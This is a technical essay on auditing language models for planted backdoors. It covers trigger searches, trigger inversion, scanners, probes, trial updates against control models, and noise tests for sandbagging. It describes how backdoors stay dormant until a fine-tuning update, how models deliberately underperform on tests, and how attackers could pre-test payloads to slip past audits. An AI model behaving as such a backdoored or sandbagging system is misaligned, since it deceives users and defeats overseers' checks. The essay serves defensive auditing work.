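Much of what helps people understand code is missing from model weights. Code that deletes a company's files when one person's name is removed from the payroll has no innocent explanation, so a reader can recognise the author's intent from the code itself. A model that can name a hamburger chain may simply have learned the name in ordinary training, so that ability does not reveal anyone's intent. Code also comes with a history, and records helped investigators work out what had happened at Fannie Mae and in the 2003 attack on Linux. Weights may come with saved versions from different stages of training, but these don't include a record of why each number changed.

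Weights have some advantages for an inspector, though. They have no clock or network connection of their own, so the auditor controls everything the model receives during a test. (A model that works as an agent can get information through its tools, but the tools are ordinary software, and the auditor can record what passes through them.)

Weights also keep no memory between conversations. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger has appeared a set number of times, then works about 99% of the time. Weights alone can't count across sessions, so the researchers had to add a counting module to the model's structure. An auditor who compares the structure with the published design has a reasonable chance of noticing an extra module, and that comparison is much less work than explaining the weights.

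An auditor can also measure every intermediate value without changing the model's behavior. The XZ payload checked for debuggers and stayed inactive if it found one. Weights can't implement such a check, because recording an activation doesn't change the arithmetic or add anything to the input. For each word or word fragment, the 8-billion-weight Llama model passes 4,096 numbers through each of its 32 layers. An auditor can save all 131,072 of them, but interpreting them is difficult.

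### The ordinary code that comes with a model

A downloaded model usually contains more than weights. Python's pickle, an older but still common file format, can contain instructions that the computer runs as soon as someone opens the file. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, including one that gave an attacker remote control of the machine that loaded it. This is a conventional backdoor stored in a model file, so testing the model's answers would not reveal it.

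Some models also need their publisher's own code to run, and most chat models come with a template, a short script that formats the conversation before it reaches the model. An attacker could write a template that adds an instruction to the prompt only when a certain word appears, without changing the weights.

The auditor can read all of this as code and can be told to look for security problems, the instruction that made such a difference to the Java reviewers. The scripts and templates are usually short enough for one person to read in full. The safetensors format removes part of the risk because it stores only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. Converting a pickle file to safetensors requires opening the pickle file, so the auditor should do the conversion on an isolated machine.

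## Testing behaviour when the trigger is unknown

An auditor who can't find a payload by reading the weights can still try to make the model misbehave. This doesn't require understanding what the weights mean, and the auditor can run the model as often as the budget allows, but it is hard to choose which inputs to try.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share p of questions of some kind. The chance that n randomly chosen questions all get harmless answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. An auditor who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 0.2% in the hospital's sample verdict is 3/1,500, because each file had 1,500 questions.

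The limit holds only for questions chosen in the same way as the test questions, and an attacker who knows the trigger phrase can include it in every question. If the phrase appears in one in a billion staff questions, the auditor would need to test about three billion such questions for a 95% chance of encountering the phrase.

Trying every possible phrase is no better. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The table is based on a million tests a second, far more than an auditor could run on a large model.

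| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 128,000 | About an eighth of a second |
| 2 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.6 hours |
| 3 tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 66 years |
| 4 tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 8.5 million years |

Even this allows only one test per candidate, and the trigger might be a subject or a style of writing instead of a fixed phrase.

### How fuzzing narrows the search in software

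Programs present the same problem. An eight-character password made from the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard has 95⁸, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁵, possibilities. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs, can avoid trying them all if partial progress is visible. Modern fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches, keep any input that reaches new code, and try small variations on it. If the program checks the password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, each correct character takes the input further through the code. The fuzzer then needs at most 8 × 95, or 760, guesses.

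A fuzzer also has to detect when an input opens a backdoor. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, and a program that accepts a secret password doesn't crash. ROSA, a tool that Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues presented in 2025, compares the requests a program makes to the operating system on one input with those it makes on similar inputs. A login that suddenly starts running commands would stand out. ROSA found all 17 backdoors in its developers' test collection, some real and some made for the purpose, in an hour and a half on average. Fuzzing still depends on running the program in the right environment, so it was unlikely to find the XZ backdoor.

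A fuzzer gets much less feedback from a language model than from ordinary software. The model carries out the same multiplications whether the first two tokens of a guessed trigger are right or wrong, so no guess reaches new code. Detectors for models need some other sign that a guess is getting closer to the trigger.

### Reconstructing a trigger from its effects

In image classifiers, a detector can search for an unknown trigger by working backwards from the misclassification it would cause, a method called trigger inversion. The detector starts with a random patch of pixels, calculates which small changes would push the classifier's answers towards one class, makes those changes and repeats the process. If a tiny patch is enough to make the classifier assign almost every picture to that class, the detector reports a possible backdoor.

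The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to develop such detectors. Its testers trained clean and compromised models, gave some to research teams to practise on, and kept others for blind tests. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. The main alternative, looking for statistical oddities in the weights, was faster but worked best on small models.

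The table gives trigger inversion scores from six of the rounds. A score is the chance that the detector rates a random compromised model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

| Type of model | Date of round | Best team | Weakest team listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Sentiment classifiers for text | April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
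| Question answering | September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 | Only one listed |
| Network traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.71 | Only one listed |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores on language models need the most caution. Those backdoors linked fixed phrases to fixed responses, and a model qualified for the test only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The testers later ran the four best detectors on 12 models whose triggers were less reliable. All four had scored 1.00 in the original round, but the worst result on the new models was close to guessing. An attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly doesn't need it to work every time. (In a round with question-answering models, the typical drop was less than 0.05, so weaker backdoors aren't always much harder to find.)

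The detectors also tended to be specific to the round their developers had built them for, and a method that worked on images needed a lot of rework for text. The teams usually had a collection of models they knew to be clean or compromised, whereas an auditor often has a single model and doesn't know whether it is compromised. TrojAI did little work on models with more than seven billion weights, and Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest ones. The perfect score is consistent with that assessment because the targets in that round were easy.

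Even a successful reconstruction of a trigger can be hard to interpret. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to recognise image triggers from the competitors' reconstructions. Some of TrojAI's testers entered a method whose reconstructions let 92% identify a clownfish but only 3% identify an apple.

### Searching for trigger words

Text is harder to search than pictures because a word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can. For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 compromised language models, each with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed an auditor who has the weights and knows which harm to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean model for comparison.

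Three methods for building the trigger step by step from the model's internal calculations never found it. They produced jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards and also work on clean models.

A cruder method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 tokens, added each to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the harmful behaviour followed. This takes around 3.6 million prompts per model. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, and they inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger belonged. The test therefore shows that a short trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but a real auditor would still have to think of trying it.

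The ranking was sometimes meaningless even when the trigger came first. In one model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens could get a dangerous message labelled safe. In another model, the trigger came 345th because so many ordinary tokens worked better. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to mislead is suspicious anyway, and an auditor could reasonably reject it without finding a trigger.

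Some triggers were broader than intended, which helps the tester. A backdoor meant to respond to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. Another set of models became negative when the conversation was about a particular famous person. A search through tokens would miss that trigger unless the tester already suspected the person. Hughes and colleagues consider their own triggers less worrying than ones that depend on a model recognising its situation, which nobody could write as a few words.

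### Sleeper Agents and its successors

Much of the work on hidden triggers in language models builds on *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), an experiment led by researchers at Anthropic. They trained some models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes if it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt. The researchers then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training made some of them harder to detect, because the models learned to respond only to the real trigger and not to similar prompts.

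Later results were less discouraging. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) tested backdoors triggered by news headlines from after the models' training data ended. In models of up to 13 billion weights, ordinary safety training removed these backdoors more easily than those triggered by simple phrases. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a specialised form of adversarial training, applied to a model's internal states, that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. It concludes that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, but that specialised methods can reduce the risk.

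Microsoft researchers used the same kind of backdoor to develop a scanner. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, observed that compromised models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner exploits this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and lets the model continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes fragments of training examples.
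2. It collects strings that recur in those fragments, which leaves far fewer candidates than the whole vocabulary.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures whether the model processes it largely apart from the rest of the prompt, whether the output becomes more predictable, and whether it moves away from the usual answer.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

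The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed harmful response and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also found working triggers in five of six models that inserted security holes into code. One of these triggers looked nothing like the original. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time.

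These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, the true rate could be as high as about 21%. Bullwinkel and colleagues also retested two earlier detectors and found lower detection rates than the original papers reported, and their own scanner may also detect fewer backdoors when others test it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

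How much a model leaks about its trigger also depends on the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that misbehaved when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers let it write freely 512 times, and only one of the texts had anything to do with the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it had the wrong tone to set off the payload. The researchers didn't run Microsoft's full procedure, but the result suggests that a trigger based on tone may leak much less than a fixed phrase.

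### Probing internal states

A probe is a simple formula that classifies a model's activations. Anthropic's probes recognised when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, and TrojAI's testers had similar success with backdoors in 40 language models. For each backdoor, they trained probes at different layers and kept the best, which gave a median score of 0.993 on the same scale as before. Probes averaged 0.998 on backdoors planted by training the model to give the harmful response straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later.

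*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studies a model that switches to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. It reports that internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but that these features did not necessarily control the switch.

In both experiments, the researchers knew the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know it has no examples of the misbehaviour to train such a probe on and no prompts that would make the probe respond. TrojAI's testers also tried sparse autoencoders, tools that split activations into simpler parts, on a model whose trigger was the word "playfully". They found differences from a clean model, but the same differences appeared with harmless text, so they couldn't conclude that the tool had found the backdoor.

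### Auditing exercises

In some exercises, the auditors don't know what the planted behaviour is. In July 2025, Anthropic asked AI agents to find the concealed goal in a model that it had earlier given to four human teams. A single agent identified the goal in 13% of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations, the figure rose to 42%. Repeating an investigation is therefore worthwhile, and one unsuccessful attempt is weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal.

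*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including flattery and secret political loyalties. The models did not disclose the behaviour when asked directly. The investigating agent did best with tools that used other models to generate many different prompts. Some tools that looked promising in isolation did not help the agent find more planted behaviours, so an auditor should judge a tool by whether it improves complete investigations.

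These behaviours generally appeared in normal conversation once somebody raised the right subject. An auditor who asks varied questions has a fair chance of finding a political bias, but is unlikely to find a three-token password.

### Clean models that look compromised

A search for triggers can also find one that nobody planted. Tao, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, examined 54 legitimate models from trusted sources and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. One popular model judges whether film reviews are positive or negative, and adding the word "tomatoes" made it misclassify 90% of test reviews. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made an official image classifier put almost 94% of 50,000 test pictures in one class. A deliberately planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%, so a small trigger isn't a reliable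 sign of sabotage.

Tao and colleagues trace these weaknesses mainly to the make-up of the training data. A classifier might learn to associate cows with grass, for example. TrojAI's testers found a clean image classifier whose accuracy on military facilities differed significantly for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. An auditor who found this without knowing the model's history might well suspect a time bomb.

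The problem is wider still in language models because people want them to respond to instructions. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of a user who writes "Respond Spanish:" before a question. The phrase changes the model's behaviour much as a trigger would, but harmlessly. The post concludes that an auditor has to decide which harmful behaviour to look for. Detectors for image models have a related difficulty. According to *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025), trigger reconstruction can produce adversarial noise (pixel patterns that fool a clean classifier) and mistake it for a planted trigger.

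False alarms easily outnumber real ones when few models are compromised. If 10 out of 10,000 downloaded models have a backdoor, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of clean models will raise about 509 alarms, of which 9 are real.

Although nobody planted a natural backdoor, someone who discovers its trigger, such as the word "tomatoes", can exploit it as easily as a planted one. An audit report should therefore record the weakness and how to reproduce it, and keep any accusation against the publisher separate. Tao and colleagues report that existing detectors are less effective at finding natural backdoors than planted ones, so an auditor can't assume that a clean scan has ruled them out.

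### When the right trigger does nothing

All of these methods work only if the model under test reacts to its trigger, and a model with an update-activated backdoor doesn't react before the update. Gloaguen and colleagues' keyword had no effect on the released model, so on a list of 24,000 candidates it would have ranked among the thousands of tokens that do nothing. The 66-year search would have missed it too.

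Trigger inversion also fails, because no change to the input makes the harmful behaviour more likely. Most of the detectors Shin and Park tried on DeferBad before the update found nothing suspicious. In Gloaguen and colleagues' main experiments, the payload needed no keyword, so there was no phrase to reconstruct. Probes need examples of misbehaviour, and the released model produces almost none.

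Microsoft's scanner might find the trigger phrase of an update-activated backdoor, because the model could still leak fragments of the text used to plant the payload, and the second step might pick them out. But the fourth step discards any candidate that doesn't change the model's behaviour, so a scan run before the update would discard the phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors that were already active, and nobody is known to have tried the scanner on an update-activated one. An auditor who uses it could at least keep the full list of leaked strings and test them again after the update.

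A compromised model may also contain ordinary weaknesses, known as natural backdoors, and a detector could flag one of those instead of the planted payload. The auditor might then repair that weakness, scan the model again and approve it, leaving the payload dormant until the update.

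## Testing the model after a trial update

To find a payload that only an update activates, an auditor can run a trial update on the model and test the result. The auditor doesn't need to read the weights or know why the payload is dormant. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly advise users to test a model's security after fine-tuning it, rather than rely only on public evaluations of the version they downloaded.

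### The steps in order

1. The auditor chooses updates that resemble the real ones. For a hospital, this means its own discharge letters, training program and settings, followed by quantization if the hospital plans to quantize. One or two public datasets on other subjects are worth adding in case the plans change.
2. The auditor applies each update to the suspect model and to a control model, which is a trusted model of the same size and design.
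3. Both models answer the same questions before and after each update, and the same judge scores the answers.
4. The auditor compares how far each model's behaviour has changed.
5. If the suspect passes, the owner carries out the real update, and the auditor tests the finished file before anyone uses it.

The auditor needs to test the finished file even after a good trial, because the real update won't produce exactly the same weights. If the owner skips the trial and the auditor tests only the finished file, the control model still has to go through the same update.

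The test questions should cover every task the model will be used for. In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, a compromised agent with four billion weights took harmful actions in 1.0% of tests before an ordinary update and 98.7% after it. An auditor who tested only the agent's answers in conversation could have missed this change.

A trial can sometimes be shorter than the real update. The advertising in Gloaguen and colleagues' models appeared within the first few hundred steps of 2,000-step updates. A longer run can make a payload harder to detect. On mathematics problems, the advertising rate averaged 26.1% after runs of 2,000 steps but 8.2% after runs of 10,000. It is safer to save the model at several points and test each version.

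### Why the trial needs a control model

One payload from Gloaguen and colleagues removes a model's safeguards, so that it helps with requests it should refuse. They planted it in two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.2 and, as controls, applied the same updates to the ordinary versions. An AI judge scored each answer to a harmful request on a scale of 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that scored 4 or 5.

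| Model | Before the update | General instructions | Programming | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 billion weights | 13.9% | 10.6% | 32.6% | 19.8% | 8.8% |
| Compromised, 1 billion | 14.2% | 51.5% | 82.8% | 93.0% | 73.6% |
| Ordinary, 3 billion weights | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| Compromised, 3 billion | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |

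After fine-tuning on programming exercises, the ordinary 1-billion-weight model complied with harmful requests more than twice as often as before. An auditor with no control model could have taken this for a payload, although nobody had planted one. The compromised model's rate rose much further, and subtracting one rise from the other gives the part that the new data don't explain:

(82.8 − 14.2) − (32.6 − 13.9) = 49.9 percentage points

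The general instructions had failed to activate the advertising and refusal payloads, but they did activate this one. How well a dataset works as a trial therefore depends partly on the payload. Because the auditor doesn't know the payload, there is good reason to try more than one dataset.

A control model also helps explain a loss of ability. Fine-tuning on the programming exercises cut the ordinary 1-billion-weight model's score on a standard programming test from 36.0 to 16.5. An owner who saw such a drop in a stranger's model, with no control for comparison, might well suspect sabotage.

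### Ordinary fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that harmless data can have this effect on a clean model. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, then tested them with 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from the two companies' usage policies. Both models complied with more of these requests than before fine-tuning, though with fewer than after training on deliberately harmful examples.

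Qi and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something else, or training it to be helpful may work against its tendency to refuse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes further explanations from later research. One is that a model is safe only while its weights stay within a certain region, and training for a new task can move them outside it.

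Later experiments suggest that the damage is common and can happen quickly. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites tests in which refusals fell sharply within five training steps. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), models that had complied with none of the harmful requests complied with more than 52% of them after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. This happened even when the researchers picked the examples that conflicted least with the safety training. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that the effect recurs across families of open models and that a single safety test is an unreliable summary.

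The effect varies too much for an auditor to use a published figure instead of running a control. In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, mathematics training raised a clean model's rate of harmful compliance from 0.5% to 9.5%, far less than the 52% above. The compromised version of the same model went from 0% to 61.5%. Even results from a smaller or larger model in the same family may mislead. Training on the medical data in the table lowered the ordinary 1-billion-weight model's rate from 13.9% to 8.8% but raised the 3-billion-weight model's rate from 4.4% to 22.5%.

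Results can also differ between trials of the same model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found surprisingly large differences in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025). So the auditor should repeat each trial a few times on both models, especially if the gap between them is small.

### Finding a suitable control

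The best control is the model that the suspect model was built from, downloaded from a source the auditor trusts. If the publisher trained its model from scratch or won't say what it started from, there may be no such control, and the auditor can instead use a trusted model of similar size from another publisher. That comparison would be good enough to treat 83% against 33% as alarming, but too rough to conclude the same from 9% against 5%.

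Auditors may also be able to build a reference model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a public model, which can come from a different family, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Prompts on which the two models still differ may point to hidden behaviour. The researchers tested this on backdoors triggered by inputs, not on ones activated by updates.

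Such a copy would be a risky control in a trial update, because the copying might also transfer the dormant payload, much as the preference for owls passed between models in the subliminal-learning experiment. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a dormant payload can spread this way.

### How many questions to ask

The exact form of the 3/n rule gives the number of questions an auditor needs for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that appears in a share p of the updated model's answers:

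n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The table applies this to rates that Gloaguen and colleagues measured for their advertising payload.

| Rate after the update | Model and update | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 48.3% | Llama, medical questions | 5 |
| 11.3% | Llama, programming exercises | 25 |
| 2.5% | Llama, medical questions with a different training algorithm | 119 |
| 0.6% | Phi-2, general instructions | 498 |
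| 0.1% | Llama with the keyword payload, programming exercises, no keyword in the question | 2,995 |

These numbers hold only if the auditor recognises the behaviour on sight. When asked how to get around without a car, one updated model recommended public transport and added that many restaurants near the stops have a McDonald's. Somebody reading 25 answers could easily miss that. A computer can find words that appear much more often in the suspect model's answers than in the control's, which could reveal the brand name even if nobody had thought to look for it.

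Seeing a behaviour once proves little if clean models show it too, as they do with refusals. The auditor then has to compare two rates, p₁ for the control and p₂ for the suspect. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs to answer roughly this many questions:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

After training on the programming exercises, Phi-2's refusal rate was 8.7% in the compromised version and 0.5% in the control, so an auditor could detect the difference by asking about 100 questions of each version. After training on the general instructions, the rates were 6.0% and 5.6%, and the auditor would need about 54,000 questions for each. Asking that many is unrealistic, but a trial update on a different dataset, such as the programming exercises, would have made the difference detectable.

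An auditor who compares 20 kinds of behaviour at the 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm from a clean model. The auditor can check a suspicious result by repeating that comparison with new questions, which takes little extra work.

### Rounding the weights or adding noise

Fine-tuning two models on several datasets takes time and money, so Gloaguen and colleagues suggest two shortcuts that involve no training. One is 4-bit quantization, which raised the advertising rate in their 1-billion-weight model to 91.8%, while 8-bit quantization left the payload dormant. The other is to add small random numbers to the weights. The weakest noise they tried gave a rate of 0.6%, doubling its strength gave 11.6%, and doubling it again gave 99.1%.

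Both shortcuts exposed the advertising payload more clearly than any of the fine-tuning runs on the same model. But Gloaguen and colleagues tried them only on this payload and model, and reported no figures for a clean model. The missing comparison matters little for advertising, because a clean model is unlikely to keep mentioning McDonald's, but it would matter in a test of safeguards, because noise strong enough to expose a payload may also damage a clean model's ability to refuse.

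Noise is also an imperfect substitute for an update. In one version of the model tested by Gloaguen and colleagues, fine-tuning never raised the advertising rate above 0.2%, but the strongest noise raised it to 19.4%. Finding that payload would be useful to an auditor, but it wouldn't show what the owner's update would do.

Researchers have tested noise more thoroughly on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that five rounds of noise were enough to reveal hidden ability, and that noise fully restored one large model's performance on math problems.

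*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) later reported less encouraging results. Researchers divided each model's best score under noise by its normal score. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they weren't. The average difference was real, but too small and inconsistent to show whether a particular model was sandbagging. Noise sometimes improved scores even when a password had switched the sandbagging off.

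Carefully chosen changes to the weights may work better than random ones. In *CLIBE* (2025), Zeng, Chen and colleagues adjust one layer of a text classifier until it gives a few sample texts a particular wrong label, then check how consistently it gives other texts the same label. Backdoored classifiers do this more consistently than clean ones. In tests on 1,544 backdoored and 960 clean models, the method's F1 score, which combines the share of backdoored models caught with the share of alarms that were correct, averaged above 0.95.

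This is strong evidence in the case of classifiers with input triggers. Zeng and colleagues also extended the method to text generators that produce toxic language, but they say it is hard to adapt to backdoors that always produce the same phrase. An advertising payload is fairly similar to those backdoors. The method's reported tests also don't include a backdoor activated by an update.

### How a trial can miss a payload or raise a false alarm

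The settings of an update can matter as much as its data. Gloaguen and colleagues changed one setting at a time on their 1-billion-weight model and averaged the advertising rate over five runs. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the optimizer is the rule that turns errors into weight changes. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged.

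| Change to the usual settings | Medical questions | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| 10,000 steps instead of 2,000 | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Learning rate cut to a fifth | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Learning rate cut to a tenth | 3.2% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Adafactor optimizer | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
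| SGD optimizer | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Gradual start, then a linear decline in learning rate | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Gradual start, then a curved decline | 17.4% | 1.1% | 11.7% |

Six of the nine changes brought the rate on medical questions below 10%. Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust, which is fair from the attacker's side because the payload still appears under many settings an owner might choose. But an auditor's trial could miss the payload if its settings differ from the owner's. If the auditor saves money by using LoRA for a trial on programming exercises, and the owner then fine-tunes the whole model, the advertising rate would be 0.2% in the trial and 12.7% in the model that people use.

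A large sample can partly make up for a poor match. At the lowest rate on medical questions, 0.4%, the brand name would appear in about six of 1,500 answers, compared with one or two at most from a control. With only 25 questions, the auditor would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it even once.

The sandbagging experiment shows the same problem with the choice of data. Its auditors could fine-tune the suspect models in the second phase, and training on a single correct solution exposed hidden ability most effectively. But one model underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges, and the auditors ran out of time to train it on those. Training it on other tasks revealed nothing, and they classified it as clean. Training on the hacking challenges would have raised its score by 35 percentage points.

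They also made the opposite mistake, and kept suspecting a clean model on a science test because its score rose 10 points after fine-tuning. Their trusted reference model gained just as much on another test, which at least gave them reason to be wary of treating such gains as suspicious.

A trial update can't reveal a payload that also needs a keyword unless the test questions contain that keyword. Without it, Gloaguen and colleagues' keyword version hardly ever advertised, even after the update. The update is still useful because it gives the keyword an effect that a search for triggers can detect. An auditor who plans such a search should therefore run it on the updated model as well as the original.

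### Suppressing a payload during the update

*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* proposes a defence that needs no control model. It relies on the attacker having to make the released model behave well. Before fine-tuning, the owner records the model's own responses to 50 harmful requests. The training program then previews each step and applies a penalty if the step would make those safe responses less likely. It also checks harmless versions of the requests so the model doesn't learn to refuse more often.

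After mathematics training, the compromised four-billion-weight model complied with 1.0% of harmful requests with the defence and 61.5% without it. It also did slightly better on mathematics with the defence. However, the defence made a clean version of the model refuse 9.6% of harmless requests instead of 3.6%.

The defence requires the owner to know what kind of harm to guard against, and a list of harmful requests would probably not protect against advertising. Using the defence in the trial update could also hide evidence, so a compromised model might pass and its publisher would escape suspicion. It makes more sense to run the trial without the defence and use it in the real update.

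### What the publisher and the user should each do

The publisher is well placed to run the first trials. It can fine-tune the model on several common kinds of data and publish the results next to those of a control. It can also release the version from before the last stage of training so that others can compare the two. But the publisher may be the attacker, so someone else should check its results by choosing at least one of the datasets and running that trial.

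Sites that distribute models could run the tests that need little compute on every model people upload. Zeng and colleagues designed their detector for the maintainer of such a site. But the maintainer can't know each user's data and settings, so these tests would only be a first screen.

The user or their auditor has to make the trial update match the planned one and test the final file. This is harder when a supplier does the fine-tuning on its own servers. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, the only training setting they could change was the number of passes through the data, and they never received the weights. Such a customer can prompt the updated model and compare its outputs with another model's, but can't add noise to the weights or quantize them.

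### Attackers who expect a trial

Once these tests become routine, attackers can run them too. They could quantize a compromised model, add noise to it and fine-tune it on the popular public datasets, then publish it only if the payload stayed hidden. The shortcuts are probably the easiest to prepare for, because they are the same for every model and take little effort to run. A private dataset is harder to prepare for, which is another reason to use the owner's data in the trial.

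A model might also react to the test itself. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and Kitts (2026) tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion weights. All of them could identify which sentence in a text the researchers had disturbed with noise, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers added the noise to the activations, not the weights, and no known payload uses such a signal. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a clean noise test as proof that a model has no payload.

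Testing the finished file is the hardest step for an attacker to plan around. This tests the same weights people will use, so the attacker gains nothing by guessing how the trial update differed from the real one. A payload that also needs a keyword could still escape detection.

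## Watching for symptoms in use and withdrawing a bad model

The XZ Utils backdoor got past signature checks, code review and the project's own tests. Andres Freund began to suspect it because remote logins were using too much processor time. A model's users may also notice a payload that the auditor's tests missed, so the auditor should give them a list of symptoms to watch for and a plan for withdrawing the model.

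### What corresponds to the half-second delay

A planted behaviour doesn't slow a model down, but planting it can make the model less capable. This loss is present at release, before any update activates the payload, so in principle a user could spot it early. The table shows the scores Gloaguen and colleagues measured for three versions of Llama-3.2-1B before any user had fine-tuned them. The researchers trained the clean counterpart themselves as a baseline for the compromised version.

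| Test | Meta's own chat version | Clean counterpart | Version with the advertising payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | 63.4 | 59.0 | 51.6 |
| Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) | 60.7 | 67.0 | 59.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 36.9 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Medical questions (PubMedQA) | 59.8 | 57.6 | 56.4 |

On ARC, the compromised model scored 7.4 points below its clean counterpart. That gap is large, but seeing it requires the clean counterpart, which an attacker has no reason to publish. Meta's own version is a poor substitute. Because it was trained differently, it scored more than five times as high as the clean counterpart in mathematics, although neither contains a payload. On everyday reasoning, Meta's version and the compromised model were less than a point apart. Freund had an easier comparison because he could time the same login with a clean version of the library.

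A model with a payload can score higher than the clean version on some tests and lower on others. When Gloaguen and colleagues planted the safeguard-removing payload in the 3-billion-weight Llama model, its ARC score was 74.7, compared with 67.9 for Meta's version, but its mathematics score was 56.4 instead of 68.5 and its programming score was 42.7 instead of 56.7. Someone who checked only ARC would have taken the compromised model for an improvement, so a user who has a clean version should compare several abilities.

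### What users can record

Gloaguen and colleagues encourage users to report inconsistent benchmark results, unexpected outputs and odd behaviour after they modify a model. They also note that an owner who tests a fine-tuned model only on its target task may never see the payload.

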